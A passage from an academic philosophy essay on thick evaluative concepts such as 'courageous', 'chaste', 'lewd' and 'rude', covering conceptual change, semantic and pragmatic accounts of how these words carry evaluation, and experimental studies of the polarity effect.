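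Eklund makes the related point in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy* that anyone defending a disputed claim must defend it in the sense in which people dispute it. If we decide to call a dog's tail a leg, the sentence "dogs have five legs" becomes true, but we haven't shown that dogs have five legs in the sense people had in mind.

### Three tests of sameness

A reformer can answer Strawson by showing that the old and new uses of a word are about the same subject. Philosophers have proposed at least three ways to tell, based on what the word refers to, what people use it for, and what evaluation it expresses.

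The test of reference cannot be only whether the word still covers the same things, because every revision of its extension would then change the subject. Sawyer distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of beliefs a person associates with the concept. In an example she takes from Tyler Burge, Alf thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and his doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in the joints. They have different conceptions, but both are thinking about arthritis, since otherwise the doctor would not be correcting him. Sawyer holds that in cases like this an objective property helps to determine which concept people have. A whole community can therefore be badly wrong about a property and later revise its conception of it. She contrasts this with "meat", which once meant food in general, because nobody thinks people have since discovered more about meat in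 that sense.

Mamin reaches a similar result without supposing that the concept stays the same. He takes concepts to be ways of thinking, so a community that changes how it thinks about marriage or rape replaces one concept with another. But both concepts can refer to the same thing, which people identify from the later point of view. The earlier community picked it out only approximately, and the present one may too.

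Both accounts assume that the word refers to some property throughout the change, which is a large assumption to make about thick concepts. If the property is non-evaluative, Shapelessness is a reason to doubt the assumption. If it is evaluative, anyone who doubts that there are evaluative facts will not accept the assumption.

A concept passes the test of function if people still use it for the same purpose. Sawyer names Sally Haslanger, Jennifer Nado and Amie Thomasson among the philosophers who appeal to the functions of concepts. For a thick concept, that purpose could be the interest that Pryor thinks led people to develop it. Extending "cruel" to cover neglect would then pass if it still serves that interest, even if the word no longer refers to the same property.

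The third test is whether a word still has the same evaluative role, for example whether people still use it to praise and to decide whom to imitate. Eklund developed a similar idea in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He called a concept's part in guiding action its normative role, and asked whether two concepts could have the same normative role but refer to different things. If normative role determines reference, they could not. Two communities that used "ought" to settle what to do would then be talking about the same thing, even if they gave opposite answers.

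This is more plausible for thin concepts such as "ought" than for thick ones. "Courageous" and "generous" are both words of praise, but they have different meanings. One could define their roles more finely, since we admire courage and generosity in different ways, but it is hard to explain that difference without mentioning what courageous and generous people do.

### From the battlefield to dissent

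In one of Stevenson's examples of persuasive definition, someone says that courage, in the true sense, is "strength against adverse public opinion". Taken strictly, this definition would exclude a soldier who faces enemy fire but has never opposed public opinion. A more moderate definition would count both the soldier and the dissenter as courageous.

Suppose the people of a small town have always called only soldiers courageous. During a popular war, a clerk argues for peace in the town assembly, knowing that she will lose her job and most of her friends. The older people say that this isn't courage. Their children call her courageous, and they mean it as the same praise their parents give to soldiers.

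By the test of reference, the answer depends on what "courage" referred to before. If it referred to a readiness to accept serious harm for the sake of a goal, which the clerk has, then she was courageous all along and the older people were wrong about her. (Elstein and Hurka's formula would also require that peace be worth what she lost.) If it referred to steadiness in the face of wounds and death, then the children are using the word for a different trait.

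We could try to find out by asking the older people about a doctor who stays in the town during a plague, or a soldier who holds his post while his friends jeer at him. If they call the doctor courageous, they were never thinking only of battle. If they also say that the soldier needed courage to bear the jeering, they are close to calling the clerk courageous too. But they may never have considered such cases, and may disagree about them when they do.

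The test of function gives a less favorable answer. If the town praised courage to keep soldiers from running away and leaving their comrades exposed, praising the clerk works against that purpose, because her speech may persuade some soldiers to go home. The children could reply that the purpose was always to encourage people to bear risks for the good of the town, and that the clerk did this too. The older people could accept that description and add that the good of the town meant winning its wars. The answer depends on how broadly we describe the purpose, which the test does not settle.

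The children easily pass the test of evaluative role, because they still use "courageous" as praise. But the town council would also pass if it announced that true courage means never questioning an order. A later generation might fail the test by calling the same soldiers courageous as their great-grandparents did, but without admiring them.

In the table, we assume that "courage" originally referred to a readiness to accept serious harm for a goal, and that the town praised it to keep soldiers at their posts.

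| Change to "courage" | Same reference | Same function | Same evaluative role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children include the clerk | Yes | No | Yes |
| The council makes it mean never questioning an order | No | Yes | Yes |
| A later generation calls the same soldiers courageous without admiring them | Yes | No | No |

In *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, Eklund says that questions about how much a concept can change and still be the same concept are "not very important". He thinks there are different ways of counting concepts, and nothing of interest depends on which we choose as long as we are clear about it. That seems right about the label "same concept". But if the children want to say that their parents misjudged the clerk, the word must have kept its reference. If they want to argue that the town's original reason for honouring soldiers is also a reason to honour her, it must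 have kept its function. The evaluative role is the easiest to preserve, and preserving it proves the least, because a successful persuasive definition does so by design.

### When to keep an inherited concept

The older people might concede that the clerk was courageous in the children's sense and still ask why the town should adopt that sense. Matthieu Queloz's book *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) is about such questions. He distinguishes the reasons a concept gives people once they use it from their reasons for using it. The fact that an act is courageous may be a reason to admire it, but a reason to keep thinking in terms of courage has to come from elsewhere.

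Queloz looks for such reasons in people's needs, whereas other philosophers have often looked for them in timeless rational foundations or in good qualities of the concepts themselves, such as precision and consistency. Which concepts people need depends on what they care about, what they can do and their circumstances. They sometimes need a vague concept, or one that conflicts with others, so he doesn't think that making a concept more precise or consistent always improves it.

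This is a better basis for extending praise to new cases than the word's emotive force. A town under siege needs its soldiers to hold the wall, so it has good reason to honour those who do. If the town later becomes strong enough to start foolish wars, it also needs people who will speak against those wars even if they suffer for it. It then has a reason to honour the clerk, and perhaps to call her courageous, because a familiar word of praise will encourage others to follow her. It may still want to distinguish her from the soldiers, as English speakers do when they talk of moral courage.

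The approach can also count against an inherited concept. Eklund suggests that "chaste" and "promiscuous" may presuppose false moral beliefs, and people who give up those beliefs may no longer need the words. Needs can also conflict, as when "forward" met a need of people who wanted to keep girls quiet, though the girls would have been better off without it. Anyone who defends a concept by appealing to needs must therefore say whose needs count and whether they are worth meeting, which is an evaluative question. The council might defend its definition of courage by pointing to a real need for discipline, but if the definition caught on, the town would lose its best word for praising people like the clerk.

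## What sentences with "chaste", "lewd" and "rude" show

Isolde has never had a lover and doesn't want one before she marries. Her great-aunt calls her chaste and means it as praise. Isolde's friend Martha knows the same facts but sees nothing good in sexual restraint, and she dislikes the word. If someone asked Martha whether Isolde is chaste, she might answer that nobody is, because restraint doesn't make anyone good. Or she might say that Isolde is chaste but that this doesn't make her any better. Which answer is right depends on how the word "chaste" conveys praise.

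Philosophers call this the location question. The praise may be part of what "Isolde is chaste" says, in which case the sentence is false if restraint isn't good. Or the sentence may describe only Isolde's conduct, and the great-aunt conveys the praise in some other way. Defenders of Inseparability have to give the first answer. Many defenders of Separability give it too, including Elstein and Hurka, whose formula for "lewd" contains the word "wrong".

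### Foot's argument about "rude"

In 1958 Philippa Foot attacked the view that a moral argument can always break down, with neither side able to settle it by appeal to the facts. She thought that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. If a man agrees that a remark caused offence in this way but denies that it was rude, people will ask him what he thinks rudeness is. Yet calling the remark rude condemns it. So a plain description seems to lead to a condemnation, contrary to the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", which is usually credited to David Hume.

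Eklund doubts that Foot's description is right. If it means only that somebody takes offence, it also fits a polite guest whose host is very touchy. If it means that somebody is justified in taking offence, it is no longer purely descriptive. But he allows that one could instead fully describe a single piece of blatantly rude behaviour, and it would still seem to follow from the meaning of "rude" that the behaviour is rude.

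R. M. Hare replied that arguments of the same form would justify ethnic insults. If being German were enough to make someone a "Kraut", and "Kraut" condemned whoever it applied to, we could derive contempt for a man from his nationality. Eklund made the same point with "lewd", using a simplified description:

1. The dance is an overt sexual display.
2. So the dance is lewd.
3. So the dance is bad in a way.

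If both steps followed from the meanings of the words, anyone who accepted the first line would have to accept the last. But a person can agree that the dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it, without contradicting herself. So at least one step does not follow from the meanings of the words, and presumably the same is true of "rude".

If the step from 1 to 2 fails, a person who sees nothing wrong with sexual display should say that nothing is lewd, as Elstein and Hurka's formula implies. If the step from 2 to 3 fails instead, some dances are lewd but need not be bad. Hare's reply doesn't show which step to give up, so philosophers have looked for evidence in how people use the words.

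### Ways to convey something

"Jack is a bachelor" means, in part, that Jack is unmarried, so the sentence is false if he has a wife. On the Semantic View, "Isolde is chaste" likewise means, in part, that Isolde is good in some respect.

Someone who says "Jack regrets selling his car" takes for granted that he sold it. This is a presupposition, and it remains if the speaker says that Jack does *not* regret selling his car.

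"Shaq is tall but agile" suggests that agility is surprising in someone so tall. The sentence is true in the same circumstances as "Shaq is tall and agile", so the suggestion doesn't affect its truth. But anyone who sees no difference between "but" and "and" has not fully learned English. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "conventional implicature" for suggestions like this, which come from the meaning of a word.

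Grice contrasted it with conversational implicature, which hearers have to work out. If someone asks Beth whether she is coming to a party and she says, "I have to work", they will conclude that she isn't coming, because her reply would otherwise be irrelevant. Her words don't mean this, and they would still be true if she came.

### Denials that sound like contradictions

Kyle (2013), in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, defends the Semantic View by comparing sentences such as these:

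- Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way.
- Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried.

Each half of the first sentence sounds normal by itself, so the problem must come from combining them. Kyle's explanation is that being generous entails being good in a way, just as being a bachelor entails being unmarried. The claim is modest, since a person can be good in a way and bad overall. He applies the view to many thick concepts, including courageous, kind and brutal, but allows that "eccentric" and "kinky" may be exceptions because people can use them to praise or condemn.

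Denials of this kind are good evidence against the view that the evaluation is a conversational implicature. Beth can say, "I have to work, but I don't mean that I won't come." It sounds much worse to say, "Taking the last piece of cake is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad in any way." Experimenters have since tested such judgements on ordinary speakers. But the other views also predict the oddity. For example, "Jack regrets selling his car, and he never sold it" sounds contradictory, though on the usual account the sale is only a presupposition.

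Kyle therefore needs further evidence against those views. He points out that "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds repetitive, while "Even Bill passed the test, and he was among the least likely" sounds fine, although "even" already suggests that Bill was unlikely to pass. If "generous" conveyed praise in the way "even" conveys surprise, adding the praise should not sound repetitive. This is weaker evidence than the contradictions, since Kyle marks the repetition as only somewhat odd. Some entailments can also be restated without sounding repetitive, as in "Bush won by a small margin, but win he did". Kyle accepts an explanation of this: the speaker first concedes something and then insists on something that counts the other way.

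Kyle argues against the presupposition explanation with an imagined conversation. Bob says admiringly that Nancy is careful with her money and not generous, so he doesn't seem to take it for granted that generous people are good. Sue then says that Nancy *is* generous and is not good in any way, which still sounds odd. Kyle concludes that the oddity can't come from a presupposition, because this conversation has none. But if a presupposition is whatever a speaker takes for granted, Sue's remark could introduce one even though Bob's did not.

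Ebenezer Scrooge is a harder case for Kyle, because Scrooge despises generosity and could sensibly say that Nancy is generous and not good in any way. Kyle replies that "a way" covers different things in different conversations. A clerk at a petrol station can correctly say that there is a way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, and give directions by road, while a clerk at a bus station can correctly say that there isn't any way, because no bus goes all the way there. Similarly, when Scrooge talks to people who share his outlook, "good in any way" may leave out the way in which generous people are good.

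This helps with Scrooge but not with Martha. The bus clerk would admit that the road exists, whereas Martha denies that restraint makes Isolde good in any way, including ways that other people care about. If the Semantic View is true of "chaste", she should conclude that nobody is chaste.

### Negations, questions and conditionals

People who object to a thick word usually avoid it even in sentences that don't apply it to anyone. Martha would be reluctant to say any of these:

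- Isolde isn't chaste.
- Is Isolde chaste?
- Isolde might be chaste.
- If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan.

None of these sentences states that Isolde is chaste. If the praise were only part of what "Isolde is chaste" means, they shouldn't convey it, and Martha would have nothing to object to. Eklund makes the same point with "lewd". If the word meant "sexually overt and bad for it", someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display should be happy to say of anybody that he isn't lewd. But she finds "Mick isn't lewd" as objectionable as "Mick is lewd". If she says that Mick is not lewd but sexually provocative, she is rejecting the choice of word, like someone who says that Oliver Hardy wasn't fat, he was overweight.

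Linguists say that content *projects* when it survives in such sentences. Presuppositions and conventional implicatures both project. For example, "Perhaps Shaq is tall but agile" still suggests a contrast. Conversational implicatures mostly don't project. If Beth had said that she didn't have to work, nobody would have concluded that she wasn't coming.

Defenders of the Semantic View have tried to explain projection in other ways. Kyle notes that people tend to hear "not happy" as "unhappy", and they may likewise hear "not chaste" as "unchaste", which Martha doesn't want to call anyone. In the question and the two other sentences, the speaker treats it as a real possibility that Isolde is chaste, and Martha should deny this if she thinks that nobody can be chaste.

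In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén replace these two explanations with one. They rely on Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs. Someone who thought that nobody was lewd could say so. If she says only that Mick isn't lewd, she suggests that this has to do with how Mick behaves and that other people are lewd.

We can test this explanation on a word that most people think applies to nobody. Someone who doesn't believe in witches might avoid saying, unprompted, that Mary isn't a witch, since this could suggest that somebody else is. But he would readily say it if a neighbour accused Mary of witchcraft. If "lewd" worked the same way, a woman who sees nothing wrong with sexual display should defend Mick's dancing by saying that it isn't lewd. It seems more natural for her to say that there is nothing wrong with it. This is some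 evidence against the Semantic View, though some people may not share the judgement.

Eklund later suggested a different defence, in which a thick word conveys two evaluations. A speaker who calls Isolde "chaste" might be saying that Isolde is good in a way, and also showing approval of valuing people for restraint. Only this approval would have to project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't explain why people can sometimes set aside the evaluation of Isolde too.

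### Suspending the evaluation

In Eklund's version of Blackburn's carnival example, the reveller says, "It just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." Eklund left out Blackburn's word "enough" because the approval of lewdness in "not lewd enough" might come from that word. The reveller seems to make sense without condemning anything.

Martha could also set the praise aside by saying, "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, her restraint doesn't make her good." An agnostic could say that one can truthfully and neutrally describe Isolde as chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. On the Semantic View, the agnostic's remark should sound as absurd as "Whether or not he is married, Jack is a bachelor." It should also sound wrong if the praise is a conventional implicature, since nobody would say, "Whether or not agility is surprising in someone so tall, Shaq is tall but agile."

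A defender of the Semantic View can reply that these speakers are not using the words literally. Even the thinnest words can be reversed in this way, as when Milton's Satan says, "Evil, be thou my good". Eklund uses the line to show that if examples like the carnival proved that thick words are not evaluative, Satan's words would prove the same about "evil" and "good", a conclusion nobody draws. This comparison weakens the carnival example more than it weakens the agnostic's remark, because the agnostic is not defying anyone's values and has said that he means to be neutral.

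A word's valence can also change without anybody rejecting the usual evaluation. "Frugal" is normally praise, but Blackburn pointed out that it is a criticism of a person whose main job is to provide hospitality. The Semantic View can allow for this. The speaker may mean something that the word itself doesn't, or, as Dancy proposed, the word's meaning may allow for different evaluations on different occasions.

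### Is "lewd" like "regret" or like "but"?

Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argued in 2016 that thick words carry presuppositions. As Felka and Franzén describe the view, "Sarah is generous" means, roughly, that Sarah is willing to give without expecting compensation, and presupposes that such willingness is good in some way. This explains why flat denials sound contradictory and why the evaluation projects.

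It is less clear how the presupposition could enter a conversation. If a colleague says that she has to meet her sister at the station, people who didn't know she had a sister usually accept that she does. Someone who calls a show lewd to people who reject the evaluation can't expect them to accept that evaluation in the same way, yet he still seems to be telling them something about the show.

The first of two further objections from Felka and Franzén is that a speaker can normally put a presupposition into an "if" clause, as in "If Jack sold his car, he regrets selling it", but "If sexually overt behaviour is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd" sounds odd to them. Cepollaro and Stojanovic had answered that "If John is female, she is popular amongst boys" is just as odd, although "she" presupposes that the person is female. Felka and Franzén attribute that oddness to the name "John", because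 the same kind of sentence sounds fine with "Carmen", which can be a man's or a woman's name.

This objection may also count against the Semantic View, which Felka and Franzén treat more favourably. Suppose everyone knows that Mick dances in a sexually overt way, and people disagree only about whether this is bad. If "lewd" means "sexually overt and bad for it", then it should be sensible to say "If sexually overt behaviour is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd". If that sentence still sounds odd, neither view has explained why.

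Felka and Franzén's other objection is that "Mick is lewd" can be true or false even if there is nothing bad about sexual display. P. F. Strawson held that a person who says the king of France is bald has said nothing true or false, because France has no king. By the same reasoning, "Mick is lewd" would be neither true nor false if it falsely presupposed that sexual display is bad. Some philosophers reply that a sentence with a false presupposition can still be true or false. "The king of France visited the exhibition", for example, seems plainly false. Felka and Franzén think that such sentences don't presuppose that there is a king, and so don't answer the objection.

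The view that thick words carry conventional implicatures avoids the problem about truth. Julia Zakkou's *Conventional Evaluativity* (2023) discusses views on which the evaluation belongs to the word by convention but isn't part of what a speaker says in using it. Felka and Franzén read her as tentatively suggesting that the evaluation might be a conventional implicature. The description could then be true even if the evaluation is false, just as a sentence with "but" in place of "and" can be true even if the contrast it suggests doesn't exist.

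The trouble is that "but" has a neutral partner in "and", and "Kraut" has one in "German", but nobody has found one for "rude", "noble" or "heroic". If Descriptive Equivalence is false of a word, no such partner exists. Presupposition fits better, because "Jack regrets selling his car" has no obvious partner with the same meaning minus the presupposition that he sold it.

### Väyrynen's background evaluations

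In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen explains how a thick word could convey an evaluation that is not part of its meaning. (He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on thick concepts, which presents many of these examples.) He starts from the fact that most people who call things lewd disapprove of lewdness, and everybody knows it. So when a critic calls a show lewd, hearers assume that she disapproves of lewd shows, although her main point is usually that this one is lewd. Her disapproval isn't under discussion unless somebody challenges it.

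Background assumptions generally project, which would explain Martha's reluctance to use "chaste" in a question. This particular assumption depends on what people usually think, so a speaker who clearly thinks otherwise can set it aside. Hearers don't have to accept the evaluation, so an objector can still learn something when a neighbour tells her that a show was lewd.

Linguists generally agree that a word's meaning should not include what general rules of conversation can explain. This favours Väyrynen if his explanation works, because the Semantic View puts an evaluation into each word and then needs something else to explain projection. But the encyclopedia's supplement points out that this advantage may disappear if people don't convey the same evaluation each time. For instance, "Isolde isn't chaste" may sound like a criticism of Isolde, while "Is Isolde chaste?" suggests only that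 chastity matters.

The flat denials are harder for Väyrynen to explain. People usually admire athletic bodies too, but "He's athletic, and not good in any way for it" sounds much better than the same sentence with "generous". Väyrynen can reply that the assumption about "generous" is more widespread and more firmly settled. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why the denial sounds like a contradiction rather than an unusual opinion.

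### "I find Mick lewd"

Felka and Franzén base a new test on an observation the linguist Oswald Ducrot made about French in 1975. A speaker who says "Il avait tort de faire cela" asserts that a man was wrong to do something and takes for granted that he did it. A speaker who says "Il avait le tort de faire cela" asserts that he did it and takes for granted that it was wrong. Only the first sentence can follow "je trouve que", or "I find that". Ducrot concluded that a sentence can follow these words only if an evaluation is part of what the speaker asserts.

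English seems to behave the same way. "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" is fine, but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" is not, because the speaker takes the teacher's niceness for granted and says only that she is Norwegian. Thick words pass this test, since people readily say "I find him generous" and "I find Mick lewd", but "I find Klaus a Kraut" fails it. Felka and Franzén infer that the evaluation in a thick word, unlike that in an ethnic insult, is part of what a sentence says.

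The test might instead detect vagueness, because some people accept "I find Mr Stette tall". Felka and Franzén answer with the linguist Christopher Kennedy's observation that "I find Mr Stette taller than Mr Bergman" sounds wrong, while "I find Mr Stette nicer than Mr Bergman" sounds fine. This suggests that people accept "I find Mr Stette tall" only when they hear "tall" as something like "too tall". Felka and Franzén concede that they have no conclusive argument against the vagueness explanation.

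The test results may also be compatible with Väyrynen's view. He denies only that a thick word's meaning includes a global evaluation, and he can accept embedded ones. "I find it courageous" might be acceptable because the speaker has to judge whether the goal was worth the risk, and "I find Mick lewd" because she has to judge where the limits of sexual display lie. The test would then show that people evaluate something when they apply these words, but not that they must think courage good or lewdness bad. Felka and Franzén leave views like Väyrynen's aside and don't claim to have refuted them.

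### Whether anyone is chaste

These views differ most in what they imply when someone rejects the value. The table covers a case in which Isolde shows the kind of restraint people call chaste, and such restraint isn't good in any way.

| How "chaste" conveys its praise | "Isolde is chaste" | "Isolde isn't chaste" |
|---|---|---|
| As part of what the sentence says | False | True |
| By a presupposition, on Strawson's account | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
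| By a presupposition that does less damage when it is false | True, but misleading | False |
| By either kind of implicature, or as a background assumption | True, but misleading | False |

On the Semantic View, "chaste" applies to no one if restraint isn't good. The great-aunt has said something false about every person she called chaste, much as people who accused their neighbours of witchcraft did. Martha can't drop the praise and keep the concept's extension, because there is no extension to keep. On the views in the last two rows, the word still applies to people but misevaluates them. The great-aunt was right that Isolde is chaste and wrong only to think this good. Martha can therefore agree with her about who is chaste, as valence revision requires.

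Eklund argues that objectionable concepts are not empty. He asks the reader to think of the most blatant example of lewd behaviour, and it seems strange to deny that it is lewd. But whether a concept is empty may vary from word to word. A woman who loses her faith can naturally say that nothing is sinful, perhaps because she takes "sinful" to mean that God forbids something. It would be more surprising if she said that nobody is chaste.

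Eklund also proposes a way to keep the evaluation in the word's meaning without making the word empty. He suggests that learning a word can involve accepting certain claims by default, even if some of them are untrue. For example, people who understand "looks red" are inclined to accept that if two patches are indistinguishable at a casual glance, either both look red or neither does. Yet in a long row of patches that runs from red to orange, each almost exactly like the next, this principle implies that the orange patch looks red. The principle can't be true in every case, but people who find this out still understand "looks red".

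"Lewd" may similarly come with two default claims, that overt sexual displays are lewd and that whatever is lewd is bad. If overt sexual displays aren't bad, the two claims can't both be true. The word would then apply to whatever comes closest to fitting both, which may well be overt sexual displays. This would explain why Foot's argument is tempting, since each step follows a rule that people learned with the word. It would also explain how Martha can reject the praise in "chaste" and still understand the word. She has a special reason to give up the default, like a logician who rejects a basic law of logic but still knows what "if" means.

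Eklund's proposal depends on the disputed idea that understanding a word involves a special attitude to particular sentences. Timothy Williamson denies this, because experts can reject almost any such sentence and still be competent speakers. The proposal also doesn't guarantee that "lewd" applies to anything. Eklund allows that perhaps nothing comes close enough, or that there is no definite answer. And because the proposal explains how "lewd" is evaluative by linking it to "bad", it doesn't explain what makes "bad" evaluative.

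### Whose judgements count

Most of this evidence consists of philosophers' reports of how sentences sound to them. Some people hear the reveller's hope for a lewd carnival as literal, while others hear "lewd" as if it were in scare quotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that several of the sentences may sound wrong unless the listener imagines a suitable situation, and that the judgements may be less firm and less widely shared than the theories need. Even if everyone shared the judgements, more than one theory could explain them.

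The sentences also show only how people use the words now. A conversational suggestion can become part of a word's meaning, as when "since", which once meant only "after", came to mean "because" as well. If that happened with "chaste", the Semantic View could be true of the word today but false a few centuries ago. Because the tests hold fixed what a word covers, they can't show whether people who start to call neglect cruel have changed the meaning of "cruel".

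Much of the best evidence comes from people who reject a word's evaluation, because they notice it in questions and negations where other speakers hear nothing unusual. Hardly anyone rejects the evaluation in "cruel", so we have few real speakers with whom to check claims about what an objector would be reluctant to say.

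## Experiments with ordinary speakers

Many philosophers hear a contradiction in "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way", but for a long time they relied only on their own reactions. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested such judgements on ordinary speakers in 2020 and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so. Their experiments concern what thick words convey now. Other experiments bear more directly on whether the evaluation can survive a change in description. They change the cases people see under a word and then measure how people classify or evaluate those cases.

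### Taking back an evaluation

In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter (2020) used Grice's cancellation test, in which a speaker conveys something and then denies that she meant it. Someone can sensibly say "There is the door" and add that she isn't asking anyone to leave, because the request is only a conversational implicature. But someone who says that Ann is a widow can't sensibly add that she isn't saying Ann's husband died. Taking back the evaluation in "rude" should sound no worse than the remark about the door if the evaluation is a conversational implicature, and as bad as the remark about the widow if it is part of the word's meaning.

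The 2020 study had 205 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who each read four sentences by an imaginary speaker called Sally. After practising with the word "contradict", they rated whether she had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely). One group read only positive thick words and another only negative ones. Two more groups read implicatures or entailments for comparison.

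In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) repeated the test with 779 people, using six positive and six negative words. Some participants read about a person's behaviour and others about her character, as in "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". The second study also included implicatures that depend less on the situation. For example, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" usually suggests that she didn't eat all of them.

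| What Sally takes back | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning ("widow") | 7.17 | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word | 7.17 | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word | 5.81 | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
| An implicature that arises in most situations ("some") | Not tested | 3.04 |
| An implicature that depends on the situation ("door") | 3.74 | 2.70 |

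These ratings count heavily against the view that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature. Even the positive words scored about twice as high as the implicatures in the second study. But the ratings don't establish the Semantic View, because presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to cancel, as Willemsen and Reuter point out. The ratings are also compatible with Inseparability. Willemsen and Reuter say low ratings would have ruled Inseparability out, but this seems too strong, because Kirchin thinks a concept can be evaluative even when a speaker uses it without praising or blaming anything.

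In 2021, the thick words as a group scored slightly but significantly lower than the entailments. It is hard to know how much this difference matters, because there were only four entailments and their scores varied considerably. People gave 8.14 to the sentence about the widow but only 6.10 to one in which Sally calls something a lake and denies saying that it consists of water. Without the lake sentence, the entailments would have averaged about 7.7, and the gap would have been wider. Several thick words scored higher than the lake sentence.

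The thick words also differed from one another. When Sally was talking about behaviour, "cruel" had a mean of 8.05, and most people's answers were close to it. "Honest" had a mean of 5.12, near the middle of the nine-point scale, but its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was 3.07. If people had chosen all nine points equally often, it would have been about 2.6. Many people must therefore have answered near one end of the scale or the other, so they probably disagreed about whether Sally had contradicted herself, rather than agreeing that the sentence was half contradictory.

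Willemsen and Reuter left out words about religion and sexual morality because many people reject the evaluations in them. This made the comparison cleaner, but nobody in these studies rated "chaste" or "lewd", the words for which a valence revision is easiest to imagine. The high rating for "cruel" shows that people can't easily take back its condemnation now, but not what would happen to the word in a community that had stopped condemning cruelty, or in one that had begun to apply the word to neglect.

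In a reply to Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, an overview of this research, Bianca Cepollaro doubted that such results could settle the dispute even about present meaning. A defender of the Semantic View can say that thick words score a little lower than entailments because people look for a non-literal reading of a sentence that would otherwise be absurd. An opponent can say that people associate the evaluation with the word so routinely that they find it hard to set aside, even though it is not part of the meaning. The opponent has more to explain, a gap of three or four points rather than less than one. But the opponent's explanation is close to what Väyrynen already says about "generous", and the test does not refute it.

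### Why praise is easier to take back

Willemsen and Reuter (2021) found that every negative word scored higher than the positive word they had paired with it. "Cowardly" scored higher than "courageous", for instance, and "rude" higher than "friendly". They call this the polarity effect, which none of the theories of thick words had predicted.

In 2020 they had already tested three explanations. One was that the negative words carried stronger evaluations. To test this, they asked 399 people how good or bad it is to behave in each of these ways, or how positive or negative it is to say that someone did. The positive words got the stronger ratings, with means of 8.1 and 8.4 out of 9, against 7.1 and 6.4 for the negative words, so this explanation looks wrong.

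Another explanation may be that people can think of exceptions more easily for positive words than for negative ones. Someone can be too honest, or brave for a bad reason, but it is hard to imagine an act so cruel that it becomes good. To keep people from thinking about exceptions, Willemsen and Reuter gave 212 participants sentences about specific acts, such as "What Tom did was courageous, but good" and "What Tom did was rude, but bad", and asked how natural they sounded. The sentences with positive words still sounded more natural (a mean of 3.81 against 2.71), and Willemsen and Reuter concluded that exceptions were unlikely to explain the effect.

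That conclusion seems doubtful. "But" suggests a contrast, so anyone who finds "courageous, but good" natural has probably thought of courage that is not good, which the design was supposed to prevent. In 2021 Willemsen and Reuter themselves called this explanation "very powerful". They also found that people spent longer on the positive words, as we would expect if they were searching for exceptions. For sentences about behaviour, people took about 7.5 seconds a sentence with positive words and 6.6 with negative ones. However, the effect also appears in sentences about character, where it is harder to explain this way. An honest remark can easily do harm, but it is harder to think of an honest character as a bad thing.

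The remaining explanation is based on social norms. Seeming to insult someone by mistake does more damage than seeming to praise them by mistake. In the last of the 2020 studies, 190 people rated how strongly they agreed that Sally should not have used a word if she didn't mean its evaluation. They agreed more strongly about the negative words (6.9) than about the positive ones (5.8). Some of the people who said that Sally contradicted herself may therefore have been objecting that she was impolite. If so, the ratings for "rude" and "cruel" overstate how firmly the condemnation is part of the words' meaning.

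In *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) found the same effect when they varied the kind of sentence in which a word appeared. More surprisingly, they also found it with thin words, where the evaluation in "good" was easier to take back than that in "bad".

The effect therefore can't depend on how a thick word combines evaluation with description. The result also casts doubt on the test. "Good" is supposed to do little except evaluate, so it is hard to see what Sally could mean by calling an act good while denying that she is saying anything positive about it. If people accept this more readily than the equivalent statement with "bad", then their tolerance when she takes back the praise in "honest" is weak evidence that the praise isn't part of the word's meaning.

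In a later paper, *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation that covers both kinds of word. They argue that we expect people to be minimally decent but do not expect them to be a little bit cruel. A shopkeeper who gives the right change has been honest, and a customer can say so without praising her, because she has only done what everybody expects. "Dishonest" has no comparable use, since a person who falls below the expected standard deserves some blame.

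Willemsen and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, many people accepted that a speaker could use a positive word and remain neutral, but very few accepted this for a negative word. In the second, participants judged good behaviour to be more to be expected than bad behaviour, while still approving of traits such as honesty in general. The third used short stories in which someone's behaviour either met an expectation or exceeded it. Participants thought that a speaker who described the behaviour with a positive thick word was giving a good deal of praise when it exceeded the expectation, but little or none when it only met it.

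This can make a valence revision hard to recognise. Suppose hardly any shopkeepers in a town used to give the right change, and people praised the few who did by calling them honest. A generation later nearly all of them give it, and "honest" still describes those who do but has lost most of its praise. The townspeople still value honesty, and would show it if someone cheated them. An observer who looked only at how warmly people used the word could mistake a rise in standards for the loss of a value.

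*Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) casts some doubt on how general the polarity effect is. It reports research on thick words in English, Dutch and Italian that combined the cancellation test with a fill-in-the-blank task and word-association data. The researchers found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words, or between moral, intellectual and aesthetic ones.

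This does not cancel the earlier results, because failing to find a reliable difference does not show that there is none. The choice of words may also matter, since Willemsen and Reuter tested only ethical words, whereas the 2026 study included words such as "smart" and "tasty". We expect strangers to be honest, but we don't expect them to be clever or to cook well, so if expectations explain the effect, it should be smaller for these words. For now it seems safest to treat the polarity effect as well supported for English moral words and uncertain beyond them.

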